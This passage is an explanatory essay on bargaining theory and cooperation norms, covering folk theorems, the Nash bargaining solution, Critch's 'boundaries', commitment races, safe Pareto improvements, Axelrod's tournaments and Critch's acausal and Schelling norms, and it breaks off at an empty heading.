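Two business partners who can inspect each other's rules may both be ready to cooperate and still disagree about how to divide the profits. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperating in every round gives each player a payoff of 3, but the players could also keep up many other arrangements, and one player may prefer one of those.

### Folk theorems

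Suppose Ann and Ben play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. They could agree to cooperate until one of them defects, and to defect in every round after that. If Ann defects, she gains 2 in that round and loses 2 in every later one. She therefore keeps to the agreement if she cares about each round at least half as much as about the one before it.

A lopsided agreement can also be stable. Suppose Ann and Ben both cooperate in odd rounds, and in even rounds Ann defects while Ben cooperates. Ann averages 4 per round and Ben 1.5. Ben may think this unfair, but if he breaks the agreement, he will get only 1 in each later round. He does best to keep it if he gives each round at least 85% of the weight of the one before.

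Game theorists call results like this folk theorems because many of them knew the original one in the 1950s, before anyone had published it. Each player has a minimum payoff, the lowest to which the other players can hold them, which is 1 in this game. The theorem says that any possible combination of average payoffs that gives everyone more than their minimum can result from some equilibrium, if the players are patient enough. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved a version in which the players would also be willing to carry out the punishments. It covers all two-player games, and larger games in which the players' payoffs can vary independently enough.

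Commitments can have the same effect in a single round. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a divorcing couple who each hire a lawyer. A tough lawyer is always aggressive, while a flexible one cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else. Whatever one spouse does, the other can do no better than hire a flexible lawyer, so they can settle amicably. With a rich enough set of commitments, two players can reach any possible outcome that gives each at least their minimum, including lotteries between outcomes.

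The commitments have to depend on each other rather than on the resulting moves, or they may be impossible to keep together. For example, if two shops each advertise that they will charge $50 less than the other, no pair of prices fits both advertisements.

These theorems are encouraging about cooperation, but as Critch (2022) points out in *«Boundaries», Part 1*, they leave too many equilibria for us to predict or prescribe much. Ben's best response is to accept an average of 1.5 if Ann is sure to insist on it, and to hold out for 3 if she is sure to give way. He needs a way to decide which agreement to aim for.

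### The Nash bargaining solution

John Nash proposed an answer in 1950. Let d₁ and d₂ be the utilities that two people get if they fail to agree. This pair is called the disagreement point. Nash's solution is the agreement that maximises the product of their gains:

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

He showed that it is the only solution that meets four conditions:

- No other agreement would be better for one person without being worse for the other.
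- If their situations are identical, they get the same.
- Changing the scale or zero point of someone's utilities makes no difference.
- Removing agreements that they wouldn't have chosen makes no difference.

The third condition is useful because one person's utilities can't be compared with another's. If we double all of Ann's utilities, every product doubles and the same agreement still has the largest product.

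Suppose Ann and Ben can split $100 if they agree, and each one's utility equals their money. If both have a fallback of nothing, and Ann gets x, the product is x × (100 − x). It is highest at 50, so they get $50 each. If Ann can fall back on $20, the product is (x − 20) × (100 − x). This is zero at 20 and at 100 and highest halfway between them, so Ann gets $60 and Ben gets $40. In general, Ann gets (100 + d₁ − d₂)/2:

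| Ann's fallback | Ben's fallback | Ann gets | Ben gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $50 | $50 |
| $20 | $0 | $60 | $40 |
| $20 | $20 | $50 | $50 |
| $10 | $0 | $55 | $45 |

The last two rows show why threats matter. Suppose each can fall back on $20, and Ann threatens to destroy Ben's $20 if they don't agree, which would cost her $10. If Ben believes her, her fallback becomes $10 and his becomes $0, and she gets $55 instead of $50 without having to carry out the threat. By the formula, any credible threat benefits Ann if it would cost Ben more than it would cost her.

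Nash addressed this difficulty in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) by extending his theory to cover threats. Each side first chooses a threat that it must carry out if they fail to agree. This makes the disagreement point part of the solution, but it rewards whichever side can harm the other most while harming itself least.

The result also depends on attitudes to risk. Suppose both fallbacks are zero again, but Ben's utility is the square root of his money, so he dislikes gambling. The product of their utilities, x × √(100 − x), is highest when Ann gets $67 and Ben gets $33. In 1975, Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky rejected Nash's fourth condition and proposed that each person get the same fraction of their highest possible utility. Ann would then get $62 and Ben $38, which gives each of them about 62% of the utility they would get from the full $100. Both solutions follow from reasonable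 conditions, and nothing in the situation determines which one Ann and Ben should use.

### Boundaries as protection for a fallback

Locks, neighbours and the police protect most people from threats like Ann's. Critch thinks bargaining theory should account for this protection. He uses "boundary" to mean a layer that physically or cognitively separates a living system from its surroundings, such as a cell membrane, a person's skin, a garden fence or a national border.

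The outcome if talks fail, called the disagreement point, can depend on what people did during the talks, although bargaining theorists often treat it as constant. If someone threatens you in a business negotiation, you might have them arrested instead of going home. Critch argues that a fixed disagreement point makes sense only if something protects it. To find the disagreement point, he would ask whether a strong physical boundary or a social convention already separates the parties. If neither does, he would ask whether they would have agreed to respect each other's boundaries before knowing which party they would be.

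If a boundary protects both $20 fallbacks, Ann's threat is empty and the split stays at $50 each. This fits the common view that people may refuse a deal but may not destroy the other side's property. Ann and Ben must still choose between Nash's solution and its rivals.

The proposal works less well when the parties dispute the boundary. Critch notes that wars between states are largely about violations of existing borders and where the new ones will be. If two states claim the same province, their borders don't determine what each can fall back on. The researcher Vladimir Nesov suggested in a reply that bargaining then moves to a harsher level, with tighter boundaries, and can escalate again if those talks fail too.

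Another solution, the "coco" (cooperative–competitive) value, avoids fixed fallbacks. It divides a game into a part where the players' interests coincide and a part where they conflict. It requires that players can pay each other and that utility is roughly proportional to money. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo objected that this fails in the games that matter most, because the stakes are too large.

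### Defining a boundary

Critch gives a mathematical definition in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*. It starts from a Markov blanket, a set of variables that separates two parts of a system statistically. Once you know the state of the blanket, learning about one side gives you no further information about the other. Critch divides the world at each moment t into four parts:

- V, the "viscera", or everything inside the living system
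- A, the active boundary, through which the system affects its surroundings
- P, the passive boundary, through which the surroundings affect the system
- E, the environment

The blanket consists of A and P. It is "directed" because influence should go outwards through A and inwards through P. Real boundaries leak, so Critch measures the leaks:

infiltration = I(Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁ ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ)

exfiltration = I(Pₜ₊₁, Eₜ₊₁ ; Vₜ | Aₜ, Pₜ, Eₜ)

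Here I(X ; Y | Z) is the number of bits of information that X gives about Y to someone who already knows Z. Both quantities are zero for a perfect boundary. Finally, the definition requires the system to make decisions that keep this arrangement going, as an animal does when it avoids being eaten.

For example, suppose a woman is at home with the curtains closed, and rain is as likely as not. If the roof leaks whenever it rains, the state of the floor carries one bit of information about the weather that didn't come through her senses, so infiltration is one bit. But if she can see the rain through the window, P already contains that bit, and the leak adds nothing to infiltration. The measure detects influences that the passive boundary doesn't reveal, so it could also miss a violation that happens in full view, such as a burglar breaking through the wall.

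Critch suggests that respect for boundaries is a natural rule for strangers to settle on, because the definition refers only to information and causation, not to anyone's tastes. He calls this speculation, though he thinks there is a theorem to find. Without that theorem, the mathematics defines boundaries but doesn't show that bargainers should use them to choose an agreement.

The definition may also fail for agents that move. Suppose a model of the world has one variable for each small region of space at each moment. A cat may go left or right, so the variables that describe its skin depend on where it goes, and no fixed set of them is its boundary. Variables such as "the temperature of the cat's skin, wherever it is" would follow the cat, but they are not basic parts of the causal model, so it is unclear how to use the model to separate the cat's inputs from its outputs.

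Garrabrant called the post his favourite on LessWrong in a year but wanted to change much of the mathematics. He doubted that boundaries divide naturally into active and passive parts, and thought a boundary should belong to both the agent and the environment. Another reader asked how the idea applies to a baby, whose boundaries develop over years, or to two people locked in a tiny closet. This reader preferred to ask which boundaries would suit a given situation and goal. That seems sensible for people, but it means they must also bargain over the boundaries, which makes boundaries less useful for choosing among agreements.

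### Races to commit

A boundary that protects Ben's fallback doesn't stop Ann from making a large demand. Suppose both fallbacks are zero, and she binds herself to refuse anything less than $80. If Ben finds out before he has committed to anything, he does best to take the remaining $20. Each of them therefore wants to commit first.

Kokotajlo (2019) named this problem in *The Commitment Races problem*. One example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws out her steering wheel wins, but if both do so at once, they crash. Which side commits "first" depends on what each knows about the other when it commits, not on the time on the clock. Becoming updateless means following the policy that looked best beforehand, which is like making many commitments at once.

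Commitments can clash even if everyone means to be fair. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies. One considers it bullying to ask for more than Nash's solution gives, and the other applies the same test with Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution. In the example with the cautious Ben, Ann might insist on the $67 she gets under Nash's solution, and Ben on the $38 he gets under Kalai and Smorodinsky's. Their demands add up to $5 more than the $100 available, so they could lose all of it.

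Agents clever enough to foresee the danger of committing too early would want to think longer first. Kokotajlo replies that each of them still gains by committing early, so they may commit before they are wise enough to do it well. People face the same temptation, but they find it hard to bind themselves and care about their reputations. Software might bind itself more easily.

*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026) considers two AI systems that each lock in a demand for 60% of a resource before either can check what the other has done. Each could add an escape clause, promising to back down if the demands turn out to be incompatible, but a system that knows the other will back down has a reason to demand more. Being readable, which helped programs cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, therefore has a disadvantage here. It can also make aggressive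 commitments more credible, and so more tempting.

Yudkowsky has suggested a rule that makes small disagreements less costly. If someone demands more than you consider fair, you accept with a probability just low enough that they don't gain by it. Suppose Ben thinks Ann's fair share is $62. If she demands $67, he should accept slightly less than 62/67, or about 92%, of the time. Ann then expects slightly less than $62, so she has no reason to ask for more than Ben thinks fair. If she honestly disagrees about what is fair, they lose the money only about 8% of the time. Ben must really be willing to refuse, so he still needs to make a commitment of his own.

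*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed a solution, but its author soon reported a potentially fatal flaw. The author still hoped that the solution could stop a small overlap between demands from becoming a disaster, which is a more modest and more plausible aim than preventing the race.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Another approach leaves the disagreement in place and makes it less harmful. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) describe two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an empty desert with oil under it. Each parliament lets a commission of experts decide whether to demand the desert. Both commissions will raise armies, since an armed country could invade an unarmed one, and they then face this game:

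| | Bobbesia demands | Bobbesia refrains |
|---|---|---|
| Aliceland demands | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| Aliceland refrains | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If both demand the desert, the countries go to war. The parliaments don't know how their commissions will play, so they can't tell whether any particular division would be an improvement. But they can instruct the commissions to raise no army and to choose as if each country would still lose 3 when both demand the desert. The commissions face the same payoff table as before, so they should make the same demands. The only change in the results is that if both demand the desert, there is no war and each country gets 1.

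This is a safe Pareto improvement, a change that leaves every player at least as well off however they would have played the original game. Each parliament must make its instructions conditional on the other doing the same, or one could send an army against an unarmed neighbour. The argument also requires that the commissions never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in their labels and in the scale and zero point of the payoffs.

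We don't have to predict the commissions' choices, but we can work out one case. In the game's symmetric equilibrium, each side demands the desert a quarter of the time, so they go to war 1/16 of the time and each side's average payoff is 0.75. The new instructions raise that average to 0.75 + 4/16 = 1.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies whether players would choose such an improvement when they do have beliefs about each other and submit programs that can read each other's code. In its example, two people's assistants must agree on a meeting time. One time is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, another is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and a third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants don't agree, both people get nothing.

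Suppose each program demands its owner's favourite time. The programs can include a second step in which they switch to the third time if their demands clash and both propose it. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each player expects to do at least as well if they are willing to renegotiate at least as far as the lowest payoff they could get from any efficient agreement, which here is 1 each. The main assumption is that nobody punishes a player for being willing to renegotiate. The theorem doesn't guarantee the average of 2 that each player would get from a coin toss between the two favourite times.

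Such a scheme could also encourage higher demands, much as insurance can make people careless. A parliament that knows two demands won't lead to war might appoint a more demanding commission. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects others to join only if the scheme doesn't have this effect, but hasn't settled how to define that condition exactly.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, widen the range of cases with "token games". The players write their moves on slips of paper, having agreed what they will really do for each combination. Take a game of Chicken with these payoffs:

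| | Dare | Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| Dare | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| Swerve | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

The players agree never to crash. If both write "dare", both swerve, which is worth 3 to each, and then each pays 12 to an outsider. They end up with −9 each, as if they had crashed, so their incentives to write "dare" or "swerve" stay the same. The outsider pays them in advance for the right to this money. If the outsider expects each to write "dare" a sixth of the time, the right is worth 24 × 1/36 = 2/3, and each player gains 1/3 whatever happens.

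This scheme works in almost any game where the players' interests aren't completely opposed, but it requires binding contracts, payments in something like money, and an outsider who can't influence the players. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also tested payments between the players themselves, without an outsider, on 50,000 random games for each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. Payments made safe improvements much more common and larger than earlier methods did, but also tended to make it harder to agree on which improvement to use, since the players could argue about how to divide the gain. This is again a bargaining problem, though with less at stake, because the players can always go back to the original game.

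This work supports making conflicts between people less destructive without changing who is likely to win. Two siblings who can't agree on an inheritance might agree to a quick arbitration instead of a lawsuit that would use up the estate, without either conceding anything about who is right. It is hard, though, to find an arbitration that both expect to have the same outcome as the lawsuit.

### Bargaining inside one agent

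A person can have the same problem alone. Suppose a woman has a free evening. Part of her wants to paint and part of her wants to see friends, and each part assigns a utility of 1 to its own plan and 0 to the other. If she adds up the utilities, both plans are worth 1, and so is tossing a coin to choose between them. If the part that wants to paint cares slightly more, painting is worth 1.1, and by this rule she should paint every free evening and never see her friends.

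Garrabrant's "geometric rationality", set out in a series of essays in 2022, replaces such sums with products, as Nash's solution does. Either plan by itself is worth 1 × 0 = 0. A coin toss gives each part an expected utility of 0.5, and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so she should toss the coin. Multiplying the painter's utilities by 1.1 doesn't change this.

This violates independence, one of the four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. If she is indifferent between the two plans, independence requires her to be indifferent between either plan and a coin toss between them. Garrabrant rejects the condition for this reason. His view explains why a fair lottery can seem better than any of its results. But it also implies that once the coin has landed on painting, she will again prefer a toss to painting, so she will keep tossing unless she sticks to the first result.

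In *Coalitional agency* (2024), Ngo builds on Garrabrant's argument. He treats an agent's goals as smaller agents that protect their own interests and bargain with each other. The whole agent also wants to make its goals more systematic, and this aim has to bargain with the other goals. Outside incentives affect each goal's bargaining position but don't dominate. A goal that gained influence early might keep it after other parts of the agent have become much cleverer, just as a childhood ambition can still affect an adult.

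It is hard to explain why later selves would keep such bargains, since nobody enforces them. Ngo suggests that someone who breaks her past self's commitments has no reason to expect her future self to keep hers. This is a good reason to value self-trust, but it doesn't determine which commitments she should keep, and her past self may have been badly mistaken. Ngo described the idea as speculative and vague, and one reader complained that it didn't explain what a goal is. In 2025 he set a broader aim of developing a "scale-free" theory that would apply equally to minds, parts of minds, and groups, and would draw on both expected utility and theories that treat the brain as a predictor.

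Jan Kulveit is looking for something similar, which he calls *Hierarchical Agency* (2024). Companies contain departments, which contain people, and it can be useful to treat all three as agents. Kulveit wants a theory that describes every level with the same kind of mathematical object, represents goals and beliefs, and covers conflicts between levels, such as when a company gains power at its employees' expense. Game theory doesn't meet the first requirement, because a coalition is a different kind of object from a player. He hopes such a theory could eventually define what it means for a whole to be kind to its parts.

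One reviewer of Kulveit's post offered a simple model of when a group counts as an agent. A choice shows intent if some beliefs and some utility function would make it the single best option. Suppose two people can each show heads, show tails or toss a coin, and both toss. Each might have a good reason, such as expecting an opponent who can predict anything else. The pair can't have one, because two tosses give an average of the four possible results, and choosing the best of those directly would be at least as good. By this test, each person is an agent but the pair isn't. The model is far too simple for companies, but it shows that the question can have an exact answer.

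### One theory or two

These ideas suggest that embedded agency and multi-agent rationality might be one theory. Garrabrant thinks boundaries are crucial to both decision theory and bargaining theory. An embedded agent has to know which part of the world is "itself" before it can ask what would happen if it acted differently, and bargainers have to know what belongs to each of them before they can identify a fallback. Critch notes that functional decision theory depends on a similar choice of boundary, because it treats everything that runs the same procedure as part of one agent. If a person is also a coalition of parts and of earlier and later selves, trusting oneself is a kind of cooperation among them.

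The two theories overlap, but each has problems that the other doesn't. The agent in the five-and-ten problem chooses between two banknotes with no other agent involved, so a theory of bargaining wouldn't stop it from finding a spurious proof. Even if Ann and Ben were both outside their world, with unlimited computing power and complete knowledge of each other's preferences, they would still have to decide how to split $100.

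A solution for bargaining between people may not work for bargaining within one person, even where the problems look alike. Ben can refuse Ann's offer and go home, so his fallback is clear. The part of the woman that wants to see her friends can't leave, and neither can the person she was ten years ago. To apply Nash's solution to them, we would have to decide what each gets without an agreement, and neither Garrabrant's products nor Ngo's coalitions specify this.

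## Attempts to derive rules of conduct

Theories that allow many possible agreements give little guidance on how to treat a partner who pays late, or whether to take something nobody is guarding. Two people have tried to derive rules for such cases from reasoning about interacting agents. The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran computer tournaments, and Critch has twice tried to work out what a very wide range of agents would accept.

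### Axelrod's tournaments

Axelrod assumed that many everyday dealings resemble a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and that a strategy's success depends on which others it meets. He therefore invited 14 researchers in 1979 to submit strategies as computer programs, as Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) recount in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*. Each program played 200 rounds against every other program, against a copy of itself, and against a program that moved at random. The payoffs in each round were 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the program with the highest total won. Two programs that always cooperated with each other would get 600 points each, and two that always defected would get 200 each.

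Tit for tat, the simplest program submitted, copies the other player's last move. It won with an average of 504 points per match. It can never outscore its partner, because it defects only after its partner has, but it did fairly well with almost every program. The top eight programs were all "nice", meaning they were never the first to defect.

Axelrod then published his analysis and invited new entries. This time there were 63 programs, and the entrants didn't know how long the matches would be, so they couldn't plan to defect in the last round. Tit for tat won again.

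Axelrod drew four pieces of advice from these results, which Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) list in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*:

- Don't be envious by trying to get more than your partner.
- Don't be the first to defect.
- Return both cooperation and defection.
- Don't be too clever.

People can follow these rules without calculating anything. The weak step in deriving them is the assumption that whatever won these two tournaments will also do well elsewhere.

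### How much depended on the tournament

The programs from the second tournament survive, and Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) used them to rerun it 25,000 times in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*. Tit for tat won 63% of the runs. A program by Otto Borufsen, which had come third in the original, won 31%, so it could have won the original tournament instead of tit for tat if the random numbers had been different.

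The other entries also suited tit for tat. They cooperated 75% of the time on average, partly because many entrants knew that tit for tat had won before and designed their programs to cooperate with it. Adding as many as four newer strategies made little difference, and tit for tat still won between 61% and 85% of the time. But when Knight and colleagues put 272 strategies into one tournament, tit for tat didn't make the top 16. Most of the leaders were programs that computers had trained on other strategies, and these programs cooperated with strong partners and exploited weak ones.

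Amnon Rapoport and colleagues changed the format of the first tournament, to which Anatol Rapoport had submitted tit for tat. They divided the 15 programs into three groups of five and had the group winners meet in a final. Over all 756,756 ways of forming the groups, tit for tat won 11% of the time, and a program by Nicolaus Tideman and Paula Chieruzzi won 30%.

The format had a large effect on which nice program won but almost none on whether the winner was nice. Nice programs won 99.7% of these tournaments. The finalists were mostly nice programs, which score within about 1% of 600 points against each other, so a few points usually decided the final.

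Rapoport and colleagues also ranked the programs by matches won instead of points, which put tit for tat last. Matches won would be the right measure for a chess league, but business partners care more about how much they earn. The researchers raise a more serious doubt about the payoffs. If a player lost 200 points when betrayed and earned 1 point per round of mutual cooperation, a single betrayal would cancel the gains from 200 rounds of cooperation. They suspected that tit for tat might not win under such payoffs, and cite simulations in which different payoffs produced different winners.

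Another assumption was that the entrants were independent. *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance* (Glynatsi and Knight, 2020) describes a 2004 anniversary tournament that allowed multiple entries. A team from Southampton University entered 60 programs that could recognise each other and collude to raise a favoured member's score, and three of them took the top places.

### Mistakes and forgiveness

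Tit for tat does badly when moves sometimes go wrong. Suppose Ann and Ben both use it, and Ann defects by accident. In the next round, Ben copies her defection while she copies his cooperation, and they go on taking turns to defect. Each averages 2.5 per round instead of 3 until another accident either restores cooperation or makes both defect every round. If each player's moves go wrong 1% of the time, the next accident is about 50 rounds away. In the long run, all four combinations of moves are equally common, and each player averages (3 + 5 + 0 + 1)/4 = 2.25.

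Generous tit for tat avoids this by ignoring some defections at random. If Ann and Ben each ignore a third of them, an accidental defection leads to only two retaliations on average before they both cooperate again.

With these payoffs, a third is also as generous as they can safely be. Suppose Ben ignores a share g of defections, and Ann considers defecting once on purpose and then going back to cooperating. She gains 2 immediately. In the next round, Ben retaliates with probability 1 − g, which costs her 3. She doesn't profit as long as

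3(1 − g) ≥ 2

which means that g can be at most 1/3.

When Knight and colleagues reran Axelrod's second tournament with 1% of moves going wrong, Borufsen's program came tenth and tit for tat did worse. Borufsen had included rules for escaping mutual retaliation. The test was slightly unfair, because other entrants might also have planned for mistakes if Axelrod had announced that there would be some.

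Glynatsi and colleagues studied 195 strategies in 45,600 tournaments with randomly chosen entrants, including some with errors and some in which a match could end at any time. No strategy did well in every kind of tournament, and tit for tat wasn't in the top 15 in any of them. They revised Axelrod's advice:

| Axelrod | Revised advice |
|---|---|
| Don't be envious | Be a little envious |
| Don't be the first to defect | Follow this if there are no mistakes or the game is long |
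| Return both cooperation and defection | Retaliate readily in short games, and be generous when there are mistakes |
| Don't be too clever | It's fine to be clever |
| | Cooperate about as much as others do on average |

The last row may be a side effect of returning what one gets. A strategy that does this cooperates about as often as its partners, so successful strategies could match the average even if matching it didn't help them. "It's fine to be clever" is also of limited use to people, because many of the clever strategies are neural networks or long tables of responses that nobody could follow in daily life. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* looks for a more usable strategy. A supercomputer search through strategies that remember three rounds found CAPRI, which is simple enough to describe in plain language and did very well in simulated evolution.

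### Extortion

Axelrod's advice against envy assumes that trying to get more than your partner will backfire. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that it needn't. They found strategies that let one player fix the relation between the two players' long-run average scores, whatever the other player does. For example, Ann can make sure that she gains three times as much as Ben over the 1 that each would get from mutual defection:

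Ann's average − 1 = 3 × (Ben's average − 1)

She needs to remember only the last round:

| Last round | Chance that Ann cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 (85%) |
| Only Ann cooperated | 1/2 (50%) |
| Only Ben cooperated | 7/26 (27%) |
| Both defected | 0 |

If Ben always cooperates, Ann cooperates in 7/11 of the rounds. He averages 3 × 7/11 = 1.91, and she averages 3 × 7/11 + 5 × 4/11 = 3.73. If he always defects, both average 1. As long as Ann keeps her strategy, Ben does best by always cooperating, even though she then takes most of the gains.

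If Ben realises that Ann can change her strategy, he can also refuse to cooperate until she offers better terms, which hurts them both for a while. Press and Dyson compare this to an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other can accept it or leave both with nothing.

Extortion does badly against players who insist on equality. Tit for tat belongs to the same family of strategies, with 1 in place of Ann's 3, so it makes the two averages equal. When Ann plays against tit for tat, only scores of 1 each satisfy both equations. Two extortioners also get 1 each. Glynatsi and colleagues suggest that this is why extortionate strategies seldom rank high in tournaments. Such strategies try to exploit everyone and can't return to cooperation with a strong partner.

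Extortion has worked better against people. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, volunteers played against computer programs. Extortionate programs earned more than generous ones when the games were long and the volunteers knew that their partner was a computer. More than half of the extortionate programs averaged more than mutual cooperation would have given them. People may accept treatment from a machine that they would punish in a person, so this is weak evidence that extortion works among colleagues. But it does show that following the advice "don't be envious" doesn't always earn the most.

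The case for not defecting first is stronger, at least when people deal with each other repeatedly and don't know when they will stop. The case for retaliating and sometimes forgiving is also good, but how much to forgive depends on the payoffs and on how common mistakes are.

### Norms for agents that never meet

Critch's *Acausal normalcy* (2023) looks for rules that depend less on who happens to be playing. It concerns "acausal" dealings between agents that can't affect each other at all, such as civilisations too far apart to exchange signals. People had mostly imagined two such civilisations simulating each other and striking a bargain. Critch disagrees with this picture on three points:

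- Agents can agree more cheaply by reasoning about each other than by simulating each other.
- It is more efficient to do what very many agents would value than to please a single imagined partner.
- These agents can also influence what all of them come to value or tolerate, so they form a kind of society with norms.

Suppose an agent is deciding whether to support a norm. She considers the practice of thinking about whether it should be a norm and supporting it if the answer is yes. If she approves of that practice, she supports the norm. Payor's lemma shows that reasoning of this form can reach a conclusion even though it sounds circular. Critch thinks moral philosophers have been doing roughly this for a long time.

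Critch expects norms about respecting boundaries to pass. For example, you should get someone's consent before entering her home, and if she lets you influence her beliefs, you should give her true and helpful ones. Similarly, a company shouldn't have free access to another company's bank accounts, and aliens should get our consent before visiting. By contrast, a norm of copying each season's fashions seems shallow to many people, and Critch thinks this is because it has nothing to do with boundaries.

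The weakest step is the one that leads to these norms in particular, because Payor's lemma applies to any norm. If drivers will all keep to the left once they can prove that the group is trustworthy about doing so, the lemma shows that they will keep to the left, and the same proof works for keeping to the right. The choice of norm therefore needs another explanation. Critch suggests that respect for boundaries is easy to agree on because they are fundamental to the existence of moral beings, but he deliberately left a full argument for later.

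### A reviewer's doubts

A reviewer on LessWrong agreed that such agents would rely on abstract reasoning, and that it is useful to think of them as a whole economy. But the reviewer thought their norms might depend on circumstances we know nothing about. For example, most civilisations might have some reason to hate logarithmic spirals, the curves seen in some seashells, and we would not know of the norm against them. Human moral philosophy could likewise reflect facts about humans and the Earth that don't apply elsewhere.

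*Acausal normalcy* partly answers this objection by suggesting that everyone would probably prefer norms that aren't impossibly hard to discover. A norm that nobody on Earth could find also can't guide anyone here. The objection still weakens the claim that familiar human norms are the ones everyone would accept.

The reviewer also pointed out that the usual reason to be nice to others is that they will then be nice to you. Powerful agents have less to fear from others, so they have less reason to be nice. It is also unclear who counts as "others". Humans might not be advanced enough to count, or our treatment of animals might already have marked us as defectors.

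Critch's argument may identify norms without giving the powerful much reason to follow them. A tenant, for example, has a strong interest in a rule that nobody may enter a home without consent, but a landlord with a long waiting list has less reason to follow it. Critch accepts that people often break such norms, and he strongly suspects that AI systems wouldn't automatically discover and obey them.

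Finally, the reviewer doubted that proofs are the right model. Searching for proofs takes too much computation, and nobody knew how to extend the results far beyond simple programs like FairBot in the prisoner's dilemma. The reviewer expected that some other mathematical argument would justify cooperating with agents who reason as you do. I think this objection is still largely right, because the programs that cooperate by proof can read each other's code, while civilisations that never meet would have to guess how the others reason.

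### Schelling goodness

Critch's later essay, *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (2026), relies on guessing instead of proof. The economist Thomas Schelling studied how people can coordinate without talking, by choosing whatever option stands out. Critch gives the example of two people who have agreed to meet in Paris tomorrow but haven't said where or when. He expects both to choose the Eiffel Tower at noon. They can be more confident of this if they both know that the phone network is down, because each then knows that the other is guessing too.

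The definition generalises this. Let Q be a multiple-choice question and P a population. S(P, Q) is the question of which of Q's choices the members of P would give most often if

- someone asked each of them separately, with little or no communication, and
- it was common knowledge that all of them were trying to give the population's most common answer.

Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. C(Q) is the same question for a "cosmically general" population, which covers all plausible intelligent civilisations. Something is "cosmically Schelling-good" if "good" is the answer this population would give most often.

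Calling something "good" or "bad" in this sense only counts for or against a plan, so "lying is bad" doesn't mean that nobody should ever lie. People can also recognise a Schelling answer without living by it. Critch describes growing up in communities where everyone playing this game would have said that premarital sex was bad, although most of them were having it.

Trying to agree makes agreement more likely. Suppose 60% of a large population lean towards "bad". The majority of 11 randomly chosen members will lean that way with a probability of 75%, and the majority of 101 with a probability of 98%. Members who lean towards "good" can work this out, and since they want to match the majority, they say "bad" too. In a version of this that Critch calls the Schelling participation effect, members of a growing group become more confident about the common answer, so more of them risk guessing,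 which makes the rest more confident still.

This works only if people know which way the majority leans. If everyone on Earth is wrong about other civilisations in the same way, asking more people on Earth doesn't help.

### The example of stealing

Critch defines stealing without referring to human law. It means violating the resource boundaries of an agent that is capable of coordination, without its permission, in a way that predictably upsets expectations about who controls what. Stable predation and parasitism don't count, because the expectations already include them. His argument has five steps:

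1. Anything that makes plans needs some of its resources to stay under its control. Even a bacterium dies if its chemical processes interfere with each other too much. Most civilisations, weighted by population, would therefore have some norm against stealing.
2. It is hard to imagine a civilisation whose main norm is "stealing is good". Every part of it would have to spend heavily on guarding its supplies against every other part.
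3. The case for "bad" is short and general, while the case for "good" needs contrived details. Intelligent beings would notice this difference.
4. Each of them would expect the others to notice it too, which makes "bad" the answer that stands out.
5. "Stealing is bad" is therefore the best guess at the most common answer.

The same argument supports "mutually beneficial trade is good", and Critch expects it to work for questions about honesty, healing and killing. He is less sure about questions of sex or gender, because those depend on human biology and history.

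One could object that the definition already contains the conclusion, since almost anyone would call it bad to upset people's expectations without their permission. Critch mostly accepts this but replies that the interesting part is how a small, obvious difference can turn into wide agreement. That is fair, but it means the guessing game adds little to the rule. The main support for "stealing is bad" comes from the first two steps, an ordinary argument about what groups need to survive.

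Critch also admits that simple arguments can mislead. Suppose 10% of the population say "good" for a simple reason, 20% say "bad" for a simple reason, and 70% say "good" for a reason too complicated for us to follow. Among the reasons we can follow, "bad" would have twice as much support as "good", so we might guess wrong.

### Dividing the question

One reader considered a civilisation whose members ban stealing from each other but willingly rob outsiders. They could agree that "bad" is the Schelling answer to whether stealing is good or bad, and still find the question unnatural. They would prefer to ask about stealing from insiders and outsiders separately, and would expect the answer "bad" for insiders and "good" for outsiders.

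Critch agreed that dividing questions in different ways is important, but he didn't accept that stealing from outsiders is good. Groups belong to larger systems, which can flourish through trade or perish through internal fighting, so stealing between groups is stealing at the next level up. He calls a norm "scale-invariant" if it helps at every level. Such norms should be common in the cosmic population because they help civilisations grow large, and large civilisations have more members. But he thought he could be persuaded that robbing outsiders is less bad than robbing insiders, since groups deal with outsiders less often.

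The reader found this plausible but replied that law enforcement is harder at larger scales, so nations may find it harder than individuals to stop exploiting one another. This seems right to me, because a ban on stealing between groups may be good for all of them together, but a strong group can still gain by robbing a weak one if nobody can punish it. Critch's reply is better support for the claim that people would name the norm than for the claim that each group has a reason to keep it.

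### Who is in the population

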